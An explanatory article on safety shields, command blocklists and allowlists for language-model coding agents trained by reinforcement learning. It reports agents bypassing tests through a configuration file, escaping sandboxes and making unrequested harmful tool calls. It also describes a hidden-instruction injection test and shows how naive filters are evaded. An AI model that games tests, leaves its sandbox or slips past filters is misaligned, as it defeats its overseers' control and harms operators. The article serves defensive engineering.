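# Blocking dangerous commands and tool calls while language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning

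## How agents are trained with tools, and what a shield does in that training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to train language-model agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer and read the results. During training, an agent attempts thousands of tasks, such as fixing a bug in software, and the developers reward successful attempts. Some of the commands it tries can delete files, exhaust a machine's resources or reach systems unrelated to the task.

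A shield checks each action before it runs and blocks the unsafe ones. The idea comes from research on robots, games and simulated vehicles, where a shield often comes with a mathematical proof of safety. For language-model agents, a shield can be as simple as a list of forbidden commands or a firewall rule.

### One task, from prompt to update

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. Each task consists of an issue (a written report of a fault, such as a calendar library rejecting 29 February), a copy of the software from before the repair, a disk image with the programs the software needs, and a set of tests. The trainer, the software that runs this process, starts a sandbox from the disk image, then gives the agent a prompt containing the issue. The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can run programs and change files.

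The agent might first search the code for the function that checks dates. It does this with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. One kind of tool call runs a shell command, a text instruction like those programmers type into a terminal. The sandbox runs the search and returns the output to the agent as text. The agent then opens a file, edits a line, runs some tests, finds that one fails and edits again. Files and running processes persist between calls, so damage from an early command remains during later ones.

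When the agent stops, the trainer extracts the patch (the difference between the edited code and the original) and applies it in a second sandbox that the agent has never touched. The trainer runs the tests there and uses the result as the reward. Amazon's trainer also leaves test-configuration files out of the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward. After collecting many rollouts, the trainer slightly adjusts the model's weights and repeats the process with the updated model.

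Agents run too many commands in training for people to read them all first, so whatever checks them has to be mostly automatic. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. A single unit of the sandbox platform at the Chinese company DeepSeek serves about 3 million a day, for training and evaluation, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In the smaller experiments of NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026), each training step covers 16 tasks with 32 rollouts apiece, and a rollout can run to 100 alternating model calls and commands. One step of about twenty minutes can therefore contain tens of thousands of commands.

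### State, action, policy and reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a language model's policy assigns probabilities to them. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

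In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent's actions are calls to four tools, which let it run shell commands, search files, edit files, and submit its work. Each tool's output counts as the next state. The reward is 1 if the patch passes a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Treating the output as the state is a simplification, because the sandbox's true state also includes every file, process, and network connection that no command has yet displayed, and a command's danger can depend on these.

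### The group-relative update

How does a single number at the end of a long rollout change the model? Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics problems without any tools. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO dispenses with it. The trainer runs the same task several times and compares the rollouts with one another. If a group has *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the credit of rollout *i*, which researchers call its advantage, is

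$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here *r̄* is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the mean. If two of eight rollouts of the calendar task pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful rollouts and less likely to produce the text of the failures. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from a change in probability, and adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

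Developers vary how they apply GRPO. Together AI runs eight rollouts per task. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, because dividing distorts the balance between easy and hard tasks, and it also drops the penalty for drift. As is usual when GRPO trains agents that take many turns, it excludes tool output from the calculation, so the update changes the probability only of what the agent wrote.

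Two properties of the formula matter for blocking commands. First, when the reward comes only at the end, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the two successful rollouts also deleted a shared cache to free disk space, the tokens for that deletion would receive +1.73 like the rest, even though the deletion contributed nothing to the repair. Together AI had a milder version of this problem when training language models: an agent could fix the fault in its first ten steps, then alter unrelated files, and still receive the reward. The developers blamed such rollouts for collapses in training, and they now exclude any rollout that runs out of time, steps or text length before the agent submits its work.

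The other property is that only differences in reward within a group count. If all rollouts of a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades. So if a filter blocks a command that every solution needs, all eight attempts fail and the agent learns nothing from that task. Likewise, if all eight attempts succeed but share a harmful habit, the formula does not penalize that habit.

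### Why exploration does harm

Exploration means trying actions to find out what they lead to. A language-model agent explores by chance, because the trainer samples each token from the policy's probabilities. Eight rollouts of one task therefore take eight different paths. Training depends on this variety. But the policy can learn from rewards only about actions that some rollout has taken, so if it learns to avoid a harmful command only through a penalty, a rollout must first run the command and cause the harm.

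Unlike a simulated robot, which usually starts reinforcement learning with no prior knowledge, a language model has already been trained on text that includes many warnings about deleting a disk. This helps less than one might expect, because the reward in a coding task comes from the tests. Damage that the tests don't measure doesn't change the reward, so the agent can repeat it without learning to avoid it.

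Ordinary commands can also do harm that few people would foresee. Huang and colleagues report two cases in which an agent caused problems without trying to break anything. In one, a DeepSeek agent ran a text search from the top of the file system. The search reached a directory of kernel information, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers, a common type of sandbox, share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a crash like this can affect other tasks on that machine. In the other case, an agent ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of output.

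Other incidents were more serious. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training at Alibaba, describes harmful tool calls that were not requested in any prompt and that the team first noticed through a firewall. OpenAI halted training again in September 2026 after its agents had once more left their sandbox, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A month later the company said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Cutting off the network is a very coarse shield because it forbids a whole class of actions, whatever their purpose.

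### Two places for a shield

In ordinary training, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues add a third component, the shield, in one of two places in this loop.

At each step, a pre-shield computes which actions are safe in the current state and gives the agent that list. The agent picks an action from the list, and that action goes directly to the environment. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action, then checks it before it reaches the environment. Safe actions pass through unchanged, and the shield replaces unsafe ones with safe ones.

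In this line of research, both are formal shields. A program computes them in advance from a written safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, with a proof that they are correct relative to that specification and model. A shield must also interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only where it could endanger safety. A shield that blocks little beyond what safety requires is called permissive.

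*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, compares the practical merits of the two positions. A pre-shield leaves the final choice of action to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must be able to take a list of forbidden actions as input. Several common algorithms have versions that do this by giving forbidden actions a probability of zero, a technique called action masking. A post-shield is easier to attach, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the agent needs no information about it. However, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that a post-shield can slow exploration and obscure the connection between an action and its reward, since the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed.

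### Shaping, constraining and shielding

The review distinguishes three families of safe reinforcement learning methods: reward shaping, constraints and shielding. Reward shaping changes the score, for instance by subtracting a point whenever the agent deletes a file outside its project folder. The constraint approach tracks violations in a second score and limits them. For example, the developer might ask for the highest task reward among policies that average no more than one forbidden connection per hundred rollouts. Both methods work through learning, so they make unsafe actions less frequent over time but can't stop a particular one, which a shield can do.

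An experiment in the review compares penalizing unsafe actions with blocking them, though it used a simulated delivery drone in a small grid world, not a language model. The drone had to reach a target while a second drone tried to collide with it, and the researchers gave a negative reward for every safety violation. With the penalty alone, the learner crashed repeatedly before it learned to avoid collisions, though it eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded learner. The shielded learner never crashed and settled on a good policy much faster. These results are averages over five runs. The grid world was simple enough for the researchers to model its dangers completely, but nobody has such a model of a computer with a shell and a network connection.

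The families can also be combined. For example, a developer can block a command and also subtract a point for proposing it, which is often the first design people think of.

### From the theory to a command filter

| Term in the theory | Counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| State | The files, processes and connections of the sandbox, of which the agent sees only the text so far |
| Action | One tool call |
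| Policy | The model's probabilities for each next token, and so for each possible tool call |
| Reward | Usually the result of the tests at the end of the rollout |
| Pre-shield | Masked decoding: software gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero while the model writes the call |
| Post-shield | A command filter that checks the finished call, or a permission gate, where the call waits until a person, a program or another model approves it |

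The correspondence is useful but loose. A pre-shield can list the safe moves for the drone in the grid because the drone has only four moves. Shell commands are free text with endless variations, so nobody can list every safe one in advance. Masking can still remove a tool from the agent's options or restrict an argument to a few values, but rules about the shell fit more naturally in a check on the finished call.

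Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one does not carry over well to tool calls either. The shield can turn the drone away from a wall, but a command that would erase a disk has no obvious safe substitute. A filter will more often refuse to run the call and return an error message, which the agent reads like any other tool output. In training like Together AI's, the update ignores the wording of that message. But the agent wrote the blocked action (the command the shield did not let run), so it receives the same credit as the rest of the rollout unless the developer treats it separately.

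Large training systems already contain network filters of this sort. Amazon's sandboxes for coding tasks drop all outgoing traffic except replies and traffic within the sandbox. For each task, DeepSeek sets an allowlist, which permits only what is listed. For example, an agent may be able to download packages from PyPI, a public library of Python software, but not from NPM, the JavaScript equivalent. A blocklist forbids only what is listed and permits everything else.

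What do such filters miss? The text search that crashed DeepSeek's kernel is a warning here, because no sensible blocklist would forbid searching files.

Even if a developer doesn't decide how a blocked action should count in the reward, the block may affect the reward by changing whether the tests pass. Yan and colleagues re-ran 500 reference patches, the known correct answers to a standard set of coding tasks, under different conditions. The verdict changed for 11 of them when the sandbox denied outgoing traffic, so a network rule can change the reward for the same code.

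An agent's behaviour without its training filter matters because a company may train it behind one set of rules and release it to customers who run it behind another, or behind none. Alshiekh and colleagues considered scoring actions corrected by a post-shield both with and without a punishment. They concluded that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions. Their argument concerns formal shields and idealised learners. A developer has to test whether a language-model agent keeps to the rules without the filter.

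## What a formal shield proves, and what a command list cannot

A blocklist checks each command on its own, whereas the formal shields of Alshiekh and colleagues evaluate an action by what could happen after it, possibly many steps later. The program that computes the shield works out these consequences from the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, which the researchers call an abstraction.

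The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. The learner has to find the cheapest way to operate the valve without being given the relationship between water level and heating cost. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

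### Computing a shield

The first step is to turn the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one time step at a time. For the wear rule, the automaton only has to record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. If the valve opens and closes again a second later, the automaton enters an error state.

This works only for safety properties, which are requirements where any violation becomes certain at some moment. One example is "the tank never overflows." The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that no gate in front of irreversible tool calls can enforce this payment rule without also blocking agents that would have complied.

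The abstraction is a second automaton. With the valve open, the level can stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres in one second. With the valve closed, it can fall by up to 1 litre. The abstraction records which changes are possible, but not their probabilities.

The program then combines the two automata into a game between the learner and the environment. Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification with a state of the abstraction. At every turn, the environment picks the next observation and the learner picks an action. The learner loses if the specification reaches its error state while the environment has behaved as the abstraction allows. The game for the tank has 602 states.

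The program solves the game backwards, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. It starts with the set *U* of unsafe states, in which the harm has already happened. It then adds every state in which, whatever the learner does, the environment has a reply that leads into the set:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \mathrm{Next}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

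Next(*s*, *a*) is the set of states that the abstraction allows after action *a* in state *s*. The program starts with the set of harmful states and adds every state in which each action could lead to a state already in the set. It repeats this step until the set stops growing, which takes time proportional to the size of the game. In the added states, the harm has not happened yet, but the learner can no longer be sure of preventing it. The states outside the final set make up the winning region, *W*. In any state *s* in *W*, the shield permits exactly the actions *a* for which every state in Next(*s*, *a*) is also in *W*.

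For the tank, the resulting shield never lets the learner open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the learner opened it at 94, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and the water would reach the overflow level of 100 if 2 litres flowed in each second and none flowed out. Starting from 93, it can reach only 99. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level is back to 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The program derived both limits, which aren't in the specification, by calculating what could happen in the following seconds.

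### Two proofs and the condition they share

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the specification always holds and the learner always has at least one permitted action. Play starts in the winning region, which contains no unsafe state. From any state in the region, at least one action keeps play there whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only such actions, so play never leaves the region. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds even before the learner has learned anything.

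They also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action within finitely many steps, while staying within the abstraction. In an environment where everything the abstraction allows happens with positive probability, the blocked action therefore carries a risk of violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. Such an environment is consistent with everything seen so far, so a shield based only on the abstraction cannot rule it out and has to block the action.

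"Minimum" is therefore relative to the abstraction. If an engineer cautiously specified an inflow of up to 5 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 84 litres. The shield would still satisfy the theorem, even though opening the valve on the real tank would be safe up to 93 litres.

Both proofs require the abstraction to cover everything the real environment does. Suppose a leaking pipe, which the abstraction leaves out, raises the water level by 3 litres in a second. The game then enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as a permanent win for the learner because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Every action counts as safe in that state, so a shield built exactly this way blocks nothing after the first event that the abstraction doesn't cover.

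An engineer could make the system raise an alarm or shut down at that point instead. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a third response, in which a program checks the assumptions about the environment during operation and repairs the specification when one fails.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on grid-world robots, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the tank, but not on a language model.

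### A purge that deletes nothing

The same calculation works on an example closer to an agent's job. A server holds a folder of data, and the specification is that at least one copy must survive. With its four commands, the agent can do ordinary work such as reading a file, copy the folder to a backup store, delete the folder, or schedule a purge, in which a separate service empties the folder. Nobody can cancel a scheduled purge, and it may run during any later step, before the agent's own command takes effect. Apart from adding this copy, the agent cannot alter the backup store.

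The table shows where each command can lead.

| Current state | Ordinary work | Back up | Schedule purge | Delete folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder only | Folder only | Folder and backup | Folder only, purge pending | Loss |
| Folder and backup | Folder and backup | Folder and backup | Folder and backup, purge pending | Backup only |
| Folder only, purge pending | No change, or loss | Folder and backup, purge pending, or loss | No change, or loss | Loss |
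| Folder and backup, purge pending | No change, or backup only | No change, or backup only | No change, or backup only | Backup only |
| Backup only | Backup only | Backup only | Backup only | Backup only |

The backward calculation starts with the loss state. The first round adds every state in which all commands could lead to loss. There is only one, in which the folder has no backup and a purge is pending. The agent might finish a backup before the purge runs, but no command guarantees this, so the state is dangerous even though the folder is still intact. The second round adds nothing, because when the folder has no backup but no purge is pending, the agent can safely keep working or make a backup. The calculation then stops.

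Until a backup exists, the shield therefore blocks both deleting the folder and scheduling a purge, and then it allows both.

By contrast, a blocklist of the usual deletion commands, such as `rm`, `unlink` and `find -delete`, lets the agent schedule the purge, because the scheduling command deletes nothing itself. The purge service then empties the folder without any further command from the agent, so the list has nothing left to block. The list also blocks deletions that would be harmless because a backup exists.

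An engineer who knows about the purge command can add it to the list. In this tiny world, the longer list prevents every loss, but it also blocks every purge of a folder that has a backup, unless the rule keeps track of backups. With the shield, nobody had to recognise the purge command as dangerous, because the danger followed from the table. The table did have to include the purge service, and a shield computed without it would let the command through too.

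Cloud storage has a close parallel. Google Cloud's *Setup Object Lifecycle Management Configuration samples* describes rules that a customer can set on a bucket (a container for stored files), such as deleting everything older than ten days. Setting the rule doesn't itself delete any files; the service inspects them later and deletes those that match, at no guaranteed time. A change to the rules can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so the service can delete a file under a rule that the agent has already withdrawn.

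By default, deleted files stay recoverable for seven days. Customers can turn this off, and they can place a hold on a file to prevent its deletion. A faithful abstraction would have to include all of this.

### Which assumptions hold for a shell or a web API

The purge example has six states, four commands and a one-line specification. A real agent's setting is harder to describe formally, starting with the specification. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 61% had no stated requirements, and another 24% included only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The few with checkable rules all concerned agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings.

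Three benchmarks test agents that call a few business APIs (interfaces through which programs request services). Fixed rules could enforce 74% of the benchmarks' requirements, and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. For example, a program can block the cancellation of a flight that has already departed. Developers can therefore often write a formal specification for such an agent, but there is no agreed formal version of "do no damage" for a general agent with a shell.

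A formal shield needs the current state as an input. During training the developer controls the sandbox, so a filter can in principle inspect the sandbox's files, processes and permissions. For a remote service, the filter has only what the service reports, and that may change between the check and the call.

Many filters check only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, filters judged the command's text and missed its effect. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the path to that directory. These reports come from agents in ordinary use, where the filter's developer does not control the machine.

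When the state is only partly visible, a shield can be cautious and permit only some of the safe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples, though exact planning in these settings is hard and sometimes impossible to compute.

The standard shield construction needs a finite list of actions, and nobody can list every shell command. Ray's theory shows that a gate can still enforce some safety policies when the possible actions are unlimited. It can enforce a policy exactly when its automaton can recognise every history that has not yet broken that policy. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping one running total per recipient per day, however many recipients and amounts are possible.

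This suits a payment API, where the recipient and the amount arrive in labelled fields. A shell command has no such fields, so the filter must first sort commands into a finite number of kinds, and the proof holds only if the sorting is right. The command `python cleanup.py` could belong to any kind, depending on what the script contains. Some facts also need judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a language model makes that judgement, Ray's exact guarantee no longer applies, because the model can be wrong.

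A sound model must include every possible outcome of every command. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work this takes. The paper's program runs a command many times in a sandbox, with different options and different files present, and derives a description of what the command needs and what it changes. For `rm` alone, it generates 8,749,056 test configurations. It correctly described 59 of the 60 commands that the researchers could check against earlier hand-written descriptions.

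That result is impressive, but the model is not sound, because the program normally tries at most four options at a time and ignores environment variables, which can change what a command does. In a large collection of scripts from GitHub, 99.998% of commands use four options or fewer, so about one in 50,000 uses more. NVIDIA's training runs can issue about 50,000 commands in a single step. If agents wrote commands the way people do, roughly one command per step would be a case that the program had never tried.

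Other outcomes would not appear in any description of a single command. `cargo build` compiles a program, but it also runs code from the packages the program depends on. Zhong and colleagues point out that a malicious package could use this to read the user's private login key. No reasonable description of a text search would have included the kernel crash at DeepSeek.

**A shield needs a safe action in every state.** Refusing a tool call seems always safe, and Ray proves that it is for policies that concern only the effects of the agent's own calls. The purge example shows the limit of this result, because refusing every further command does not save the folder when a purge is pending and there is no backup.

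The developer can change the specification to "the agent never schedules a purge without a backup". Refusing commands is then always enough to meet the specification, but the guarantee covers only the agent's actions, not whether the data survives. During training, the developer can also end the rollout and destroy the sandbox. This is a safe fallback for anything inside the sandbox, but it does not stop a purge on an outside service.

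For an open-ended shell, the model fails completely and the other assumptions hold only partly. A developer can still prove that the filter never passes a call to the purge tool, if the agent has no other route to the purge service, but nobody can prove in the same way that no data will be lost.

### A guarantee for a small set of tools

More of a formal shield's guarantees hold when the agent has only a few tools. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a shield for language models in a toy file system. The models could make only six kinds of call: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Halting hands control to a person, which the researchers assume is always safe. The shield's state consists of four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and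 whether it has received confirmation for the change.

The researchers listed the possible outcomes of each call and estimated their probabilities from 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. The shield treats a call that is missing from the logs as maximally uncertain and blocks it if it could lead to harm. A simpler shield, which used the estimated probabilities without allowing for uncertainty, certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial program still caused harm every time.

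The shield guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm within ten calls stays below a chosen limit, here 5%, whichever model is behind it. The tests covered the scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen2.5 language models, with 150 episodes each. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The largest model did harm in 31 of the 39 episodes with this attack when it ran without the shield, while none of the 1,050 episodes run with the shield ended in harm.

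This is direct evidence from language models, but the models were not learning during the experiment. They also replied with only the name of a tool, so the set of possible actions was finite by design. The guarantee holds only if the researchers' list of outcomes includes every possible one. The four facts must also capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei checked the facts with a statistical test, which detected a problem when they removed the one about confirmation. They note that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove it adequate.

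*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly relaxes the need for an exact model. It proves that its shields are sound for every environment in a set, so the guarantee holds as long as the real environment is in that set. The set still needs a finite abstraction.

### What the Tempest extension makes easier

Even where a good model exists, few reinforcement learning researchers have used formal shields, partly because the software was awkward to use. Tempest, a program that computes shields for environments with chance events, ran from the command line and produced a lookup table, which users had to write their own code to connect to their training software.

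*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) removes this obstacle with TempestPy, a Python library. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The user supplies a model, a safety property and the highest risk to accept. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A few lines of code then attach the result to the environment as a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action in a state is safe enough, the pre-shield permits the least risky ones.

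The extension also handles games in which both chance and an opponent affect the outcome, and its calculations preserve the formal guarantee. Tempest previously had no sound method for such games.

Building the model is still the hard part, but software can do it automatically for one family of environments. Minigrid Safe is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other characters that can chase or obstruct the learner. The software translates each world into a model in PRISM, a language for describing systems with chance events.

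In one of these worlds, the learner had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The shielded learners earned a high reward early and rarely fell in, while the unshielded one kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shielded learner quickly reached the goal and avoided the adversary, which the unshielded one never learned to do. Both results are averages over five runs, and neither involved a language model.

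For any other environment, the user has to write the PRISM model and a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. TempestPy also stores every state individually, so it can handle only small models. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods can handle up to billions of states, but a model that tracks thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a sandbox already has about one billion. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add automatic translations for a robotics simulator and a library of multi-agent environments, but they do not mention one for a shell.

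## Choosing the rules and the place where they are enforced

Nobody has a complete model of a shell, so a developer training a coding agent has to write the rules by hand. The right rules depend on the machines that run the agents, what those machines can reach, and how the trainer calculates the reward.

### What to protect

The training run itself is often the nearest thing an agent can damage. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* describes using 512 graphics processors across 64 machines to train the language model Nemotron 3 Super to repair software. Each agent works in a container with its own files. Large shared clusters typically don't give users administrator rights, which rules out Docker, a common container program. NVIDIA instead uses Apptainer, whose containers share the machine's memory as well as its kernel.

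An agent whose test server hangs might reasonably run `pkill python`, which ends every process whose name contains "python". On a shared machine, this could also end the training program or the server that runs the language model. NVIDIA therefore intercepts commands such as `killall` and `pkill` with a blocklist of text patterns. A separate watchdog program kills processes that use too much memory.

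NVIDIA notes that both safeguards matter less under Docker or Podman because they isolate each container's processes and memory by default. There, `pkill python` would end only the agent's own programs, so blocking it would remove a useful command and protect very little. Other developers have judged similar commands safe. The source file *safe.go*, which lists safe commands for a coding tool, includes both `kill` and `killall`.

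The easiest way to protect data and outside services is to keep them out of the agent's reach. An agent that repairs a calendar library doesn't need customer records or a cloud password, and if the sandbox contains neither, developers don't have to write rules to protect them.

The rules also need to protect the reward. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues) contains more than 8,100 coding tasks built from past changes to public software on GitHub. The correct repair is usually still online, so an agent with open internet access could download it instead of writing it. The download would harm nobody, but the agent would earn a reward for work it didn't do.

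Outside services can also make the reward unreliable. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped the tasks with inconsistent results, which came mostly from calls to outside services and small errors in decimal arithmetic. After blocking the network, a developer should check that each task's known correct answer still passes its tests.

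### Allowlist or blocklist

The two kinds of list differ most on a command that nobody foresaw: a blocklist lets it run, and an allowlist stops it.

Reacher, a small tool that gives a language model access to servers, blocks any command that contains text on its blocklist. If the list includes `rm -rf`, Reacher blocks `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which only clears temporary files. But that entry doesn't match `rm -r -f /home/user`, which has the same effect as `rm -rf /home/user`.

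An allowlist of program names is either too strict for a coding agent or restricts the agent much less than it appears to. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, recommends an allowlist of programs that only read or format text, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. The list deliberately leaves out shells, editors, interpreters, package managers and network tools. An agent limited to this list could read the calendar library but couldn't run its tests, because the tests need Python. If the developer adds Python, the agent can write and run a program that does almost anything.

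A command's options matter as well as its name. *Shell Tool*, the documentation of another small project, lists `find` under file inspection, but `find` erases the files it matches when run with `-delete`.

Developers can combine an allowlist with a blocklist. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* compares the start of each command with both lists, and the blocklist takes precedence. For example, a developer could allow `git` but block `git push`, which sends changes to another machine.

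The choice between a blocklist and an allowlist should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. Inside a disposable sandbox, a missed `rm` ruins one rollout, so a blocklist is usually enough. A command that reaches an outside account can do lasting harm, so an allowlist of addresses is safer there, and it is easy to write because a coding task has few legitimate destinations. An allowlist's mistakes are also easier to find, because the log shows a refusal whenever it stops a command the agent needed, while a harmful command that a blocklist missed looks like any other entry.

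### Where the check sits

A developer can enforce a rule at several points between the agent's choice and its effect.

| Layer | What the check can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools offered | The name of each tool | What the agent does with a permitted tool |
| Command text | The characters the agent wrote | The contents of scripts and the values of variables |
| Parsed arguments | The program, its options, file paths and addresses | What the program does after it starts |
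| Scope of an API credential | The account and the kind of operation requested | Anything inside the sandbox, or misuse of a permitted operation |
| Operating system | File access and connections, including those of child processes | Why a program writes to a file, and whether the new contents are right |

**The tool list** is the simplest layer. MainWP, which makes software for managing websites, removes a blocked tool from every listing and help page, so the agent never encounters it. This works well when each tool does one thing, but it restricts little if one of the tools is a shell, because, as GitHub warns its users, a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. R2E-Gym's basic agent, for example, has only a shell, a file editor and a search tool, nearly the same list as Together AI's.

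**Text patterns** are easy to get wrong. A sample configuration from Augment Code, a maker of coding agents, uses the pattern `^(ls|pwd|echo|cat|grep)\s` to permit five harmless programs and denies every other command. The pattern matches any text that starts with one of the five names and a space, so if applied to the raw text, it would permit `cat notes.txt; rm -r data`. It would also reject a plain `pwd`, because no space follows the name.

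**Parsing** the command first removes some of these errors. LimaCharlie, a security company, splits each command at symbols such as `;` and `|` so that the filter checks `rm -r data` separately. It also handles wrappers, programs like `timeout` and `nohup` that start another program. Both are on the safe list in *safe.go*, so a filter that compared only the first word with that list would allow `timeout 60 rm -r data`.

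Calls to tools with labelled fields, like the payment API, need less parsing. In the code editor Zed, a rule for the deletion tool checks the path directly, while a rule for the terminal can check only the command string.

Neither pattern matching nor parsing can check what a command such as `cargo build` does after it starts. *Tools Configuration*, the manual of a small agent project, warns of this gap in the project's own filter and recommends containers or virtual machines for untrusted code. Coding agents routinely run code they have just written, so the gap affects much of their ordinary work.

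**Credentials** limit what an agent can do on outside services, whichever command or script makes the request. For example, one GitHub tool that analyses automated workflows needs only permission to read them. If an agent's credential grants nothing more, a script that tries to delete a workflow will fail. Permissions can be broad, though. In an example from Solace's *Configuring Tools*, a single permission covers calls to a database tool, whether the query reads one row or deletes a table.

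**The operating system** can restrict every program the agent starts, so its limits apply to scripts as well as typed commands. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* prevents agents from reading the user's login keys, limits writing to the current folder and `/tmp`, and permits connections only to listed addresses. But these limits allow any change within the current folder, so the agent can still delete the whole project or weaken a test instead of fixing the fault.

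Layers are also useful because software has bugs. In the Cursor code editor's support forum thread *Agent running commands that are not on allowlist*, a user reported that the agent was running commands outside the allowlist, and the support team called the problem critical. Before a training run, a developer should send the filter several commands it should block and confirm that none runs.

### Rules that serve stability or honest scoring

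Many refusals in coding environments have little to do with safety. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced an influential set of tools for coding agents. Golubev and colleagues followed its design when they trained a 72-billion-parameter model that could run arbitrary shell commands in its sandbox. Training raised the share of problems the model solved on a standard benchmark from 11% to 39%.

SWE-agent's best-known guard checks the file after each edit for a few kinds of error, such as bad indentation or an undefined name. If the edit has introduced one, the tool undoes the edit and shows the agent the error, the rejected version and the original. The developers found all three useful. Without the error, the agent could misdiagnose its mistake, and without the rejected version, it more often repeated the same command.

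The guard makes the agent more effective, but it also restricts how the agent can work. To remove an argument from a function, for instance, the agent must first remove every use of the argument, or change everything in a single edit. If it starts with the function's first line, the remaining uses become undefined names and the tool undoes the edit. The developers conclude that a guard is worth adding if it prevents errors more often than it obstructs good work.

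*SWE-agent* (Phung, 2026), a guide to building a similar agent, reports that SWE-agent's code also has a blocklist. Before a command runs, the program compares it with the blocklist and checks its syntax. If either check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again. The tool for submitting work doesn't run the tests, because the result would give the agent a preview of its score.

Rules also commonly block interactive programs, such as text editors and Python prompts, because they wait for input that nobody types. According to CLI Agent Spec, a catalogue of problems that agents have with command-line programs, the process hangs until a time limit ends it. The agent may mistake this for a slow command and start another. Pydantic's shell tool blocks interactive commands outright. The drawback is that debuggers are interactive too. Princeton NLP, a research group behind SWE-agent,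 instead built special tools that let its agent use a debugger in security puzzles, and the agent did worse without its interactive tools.

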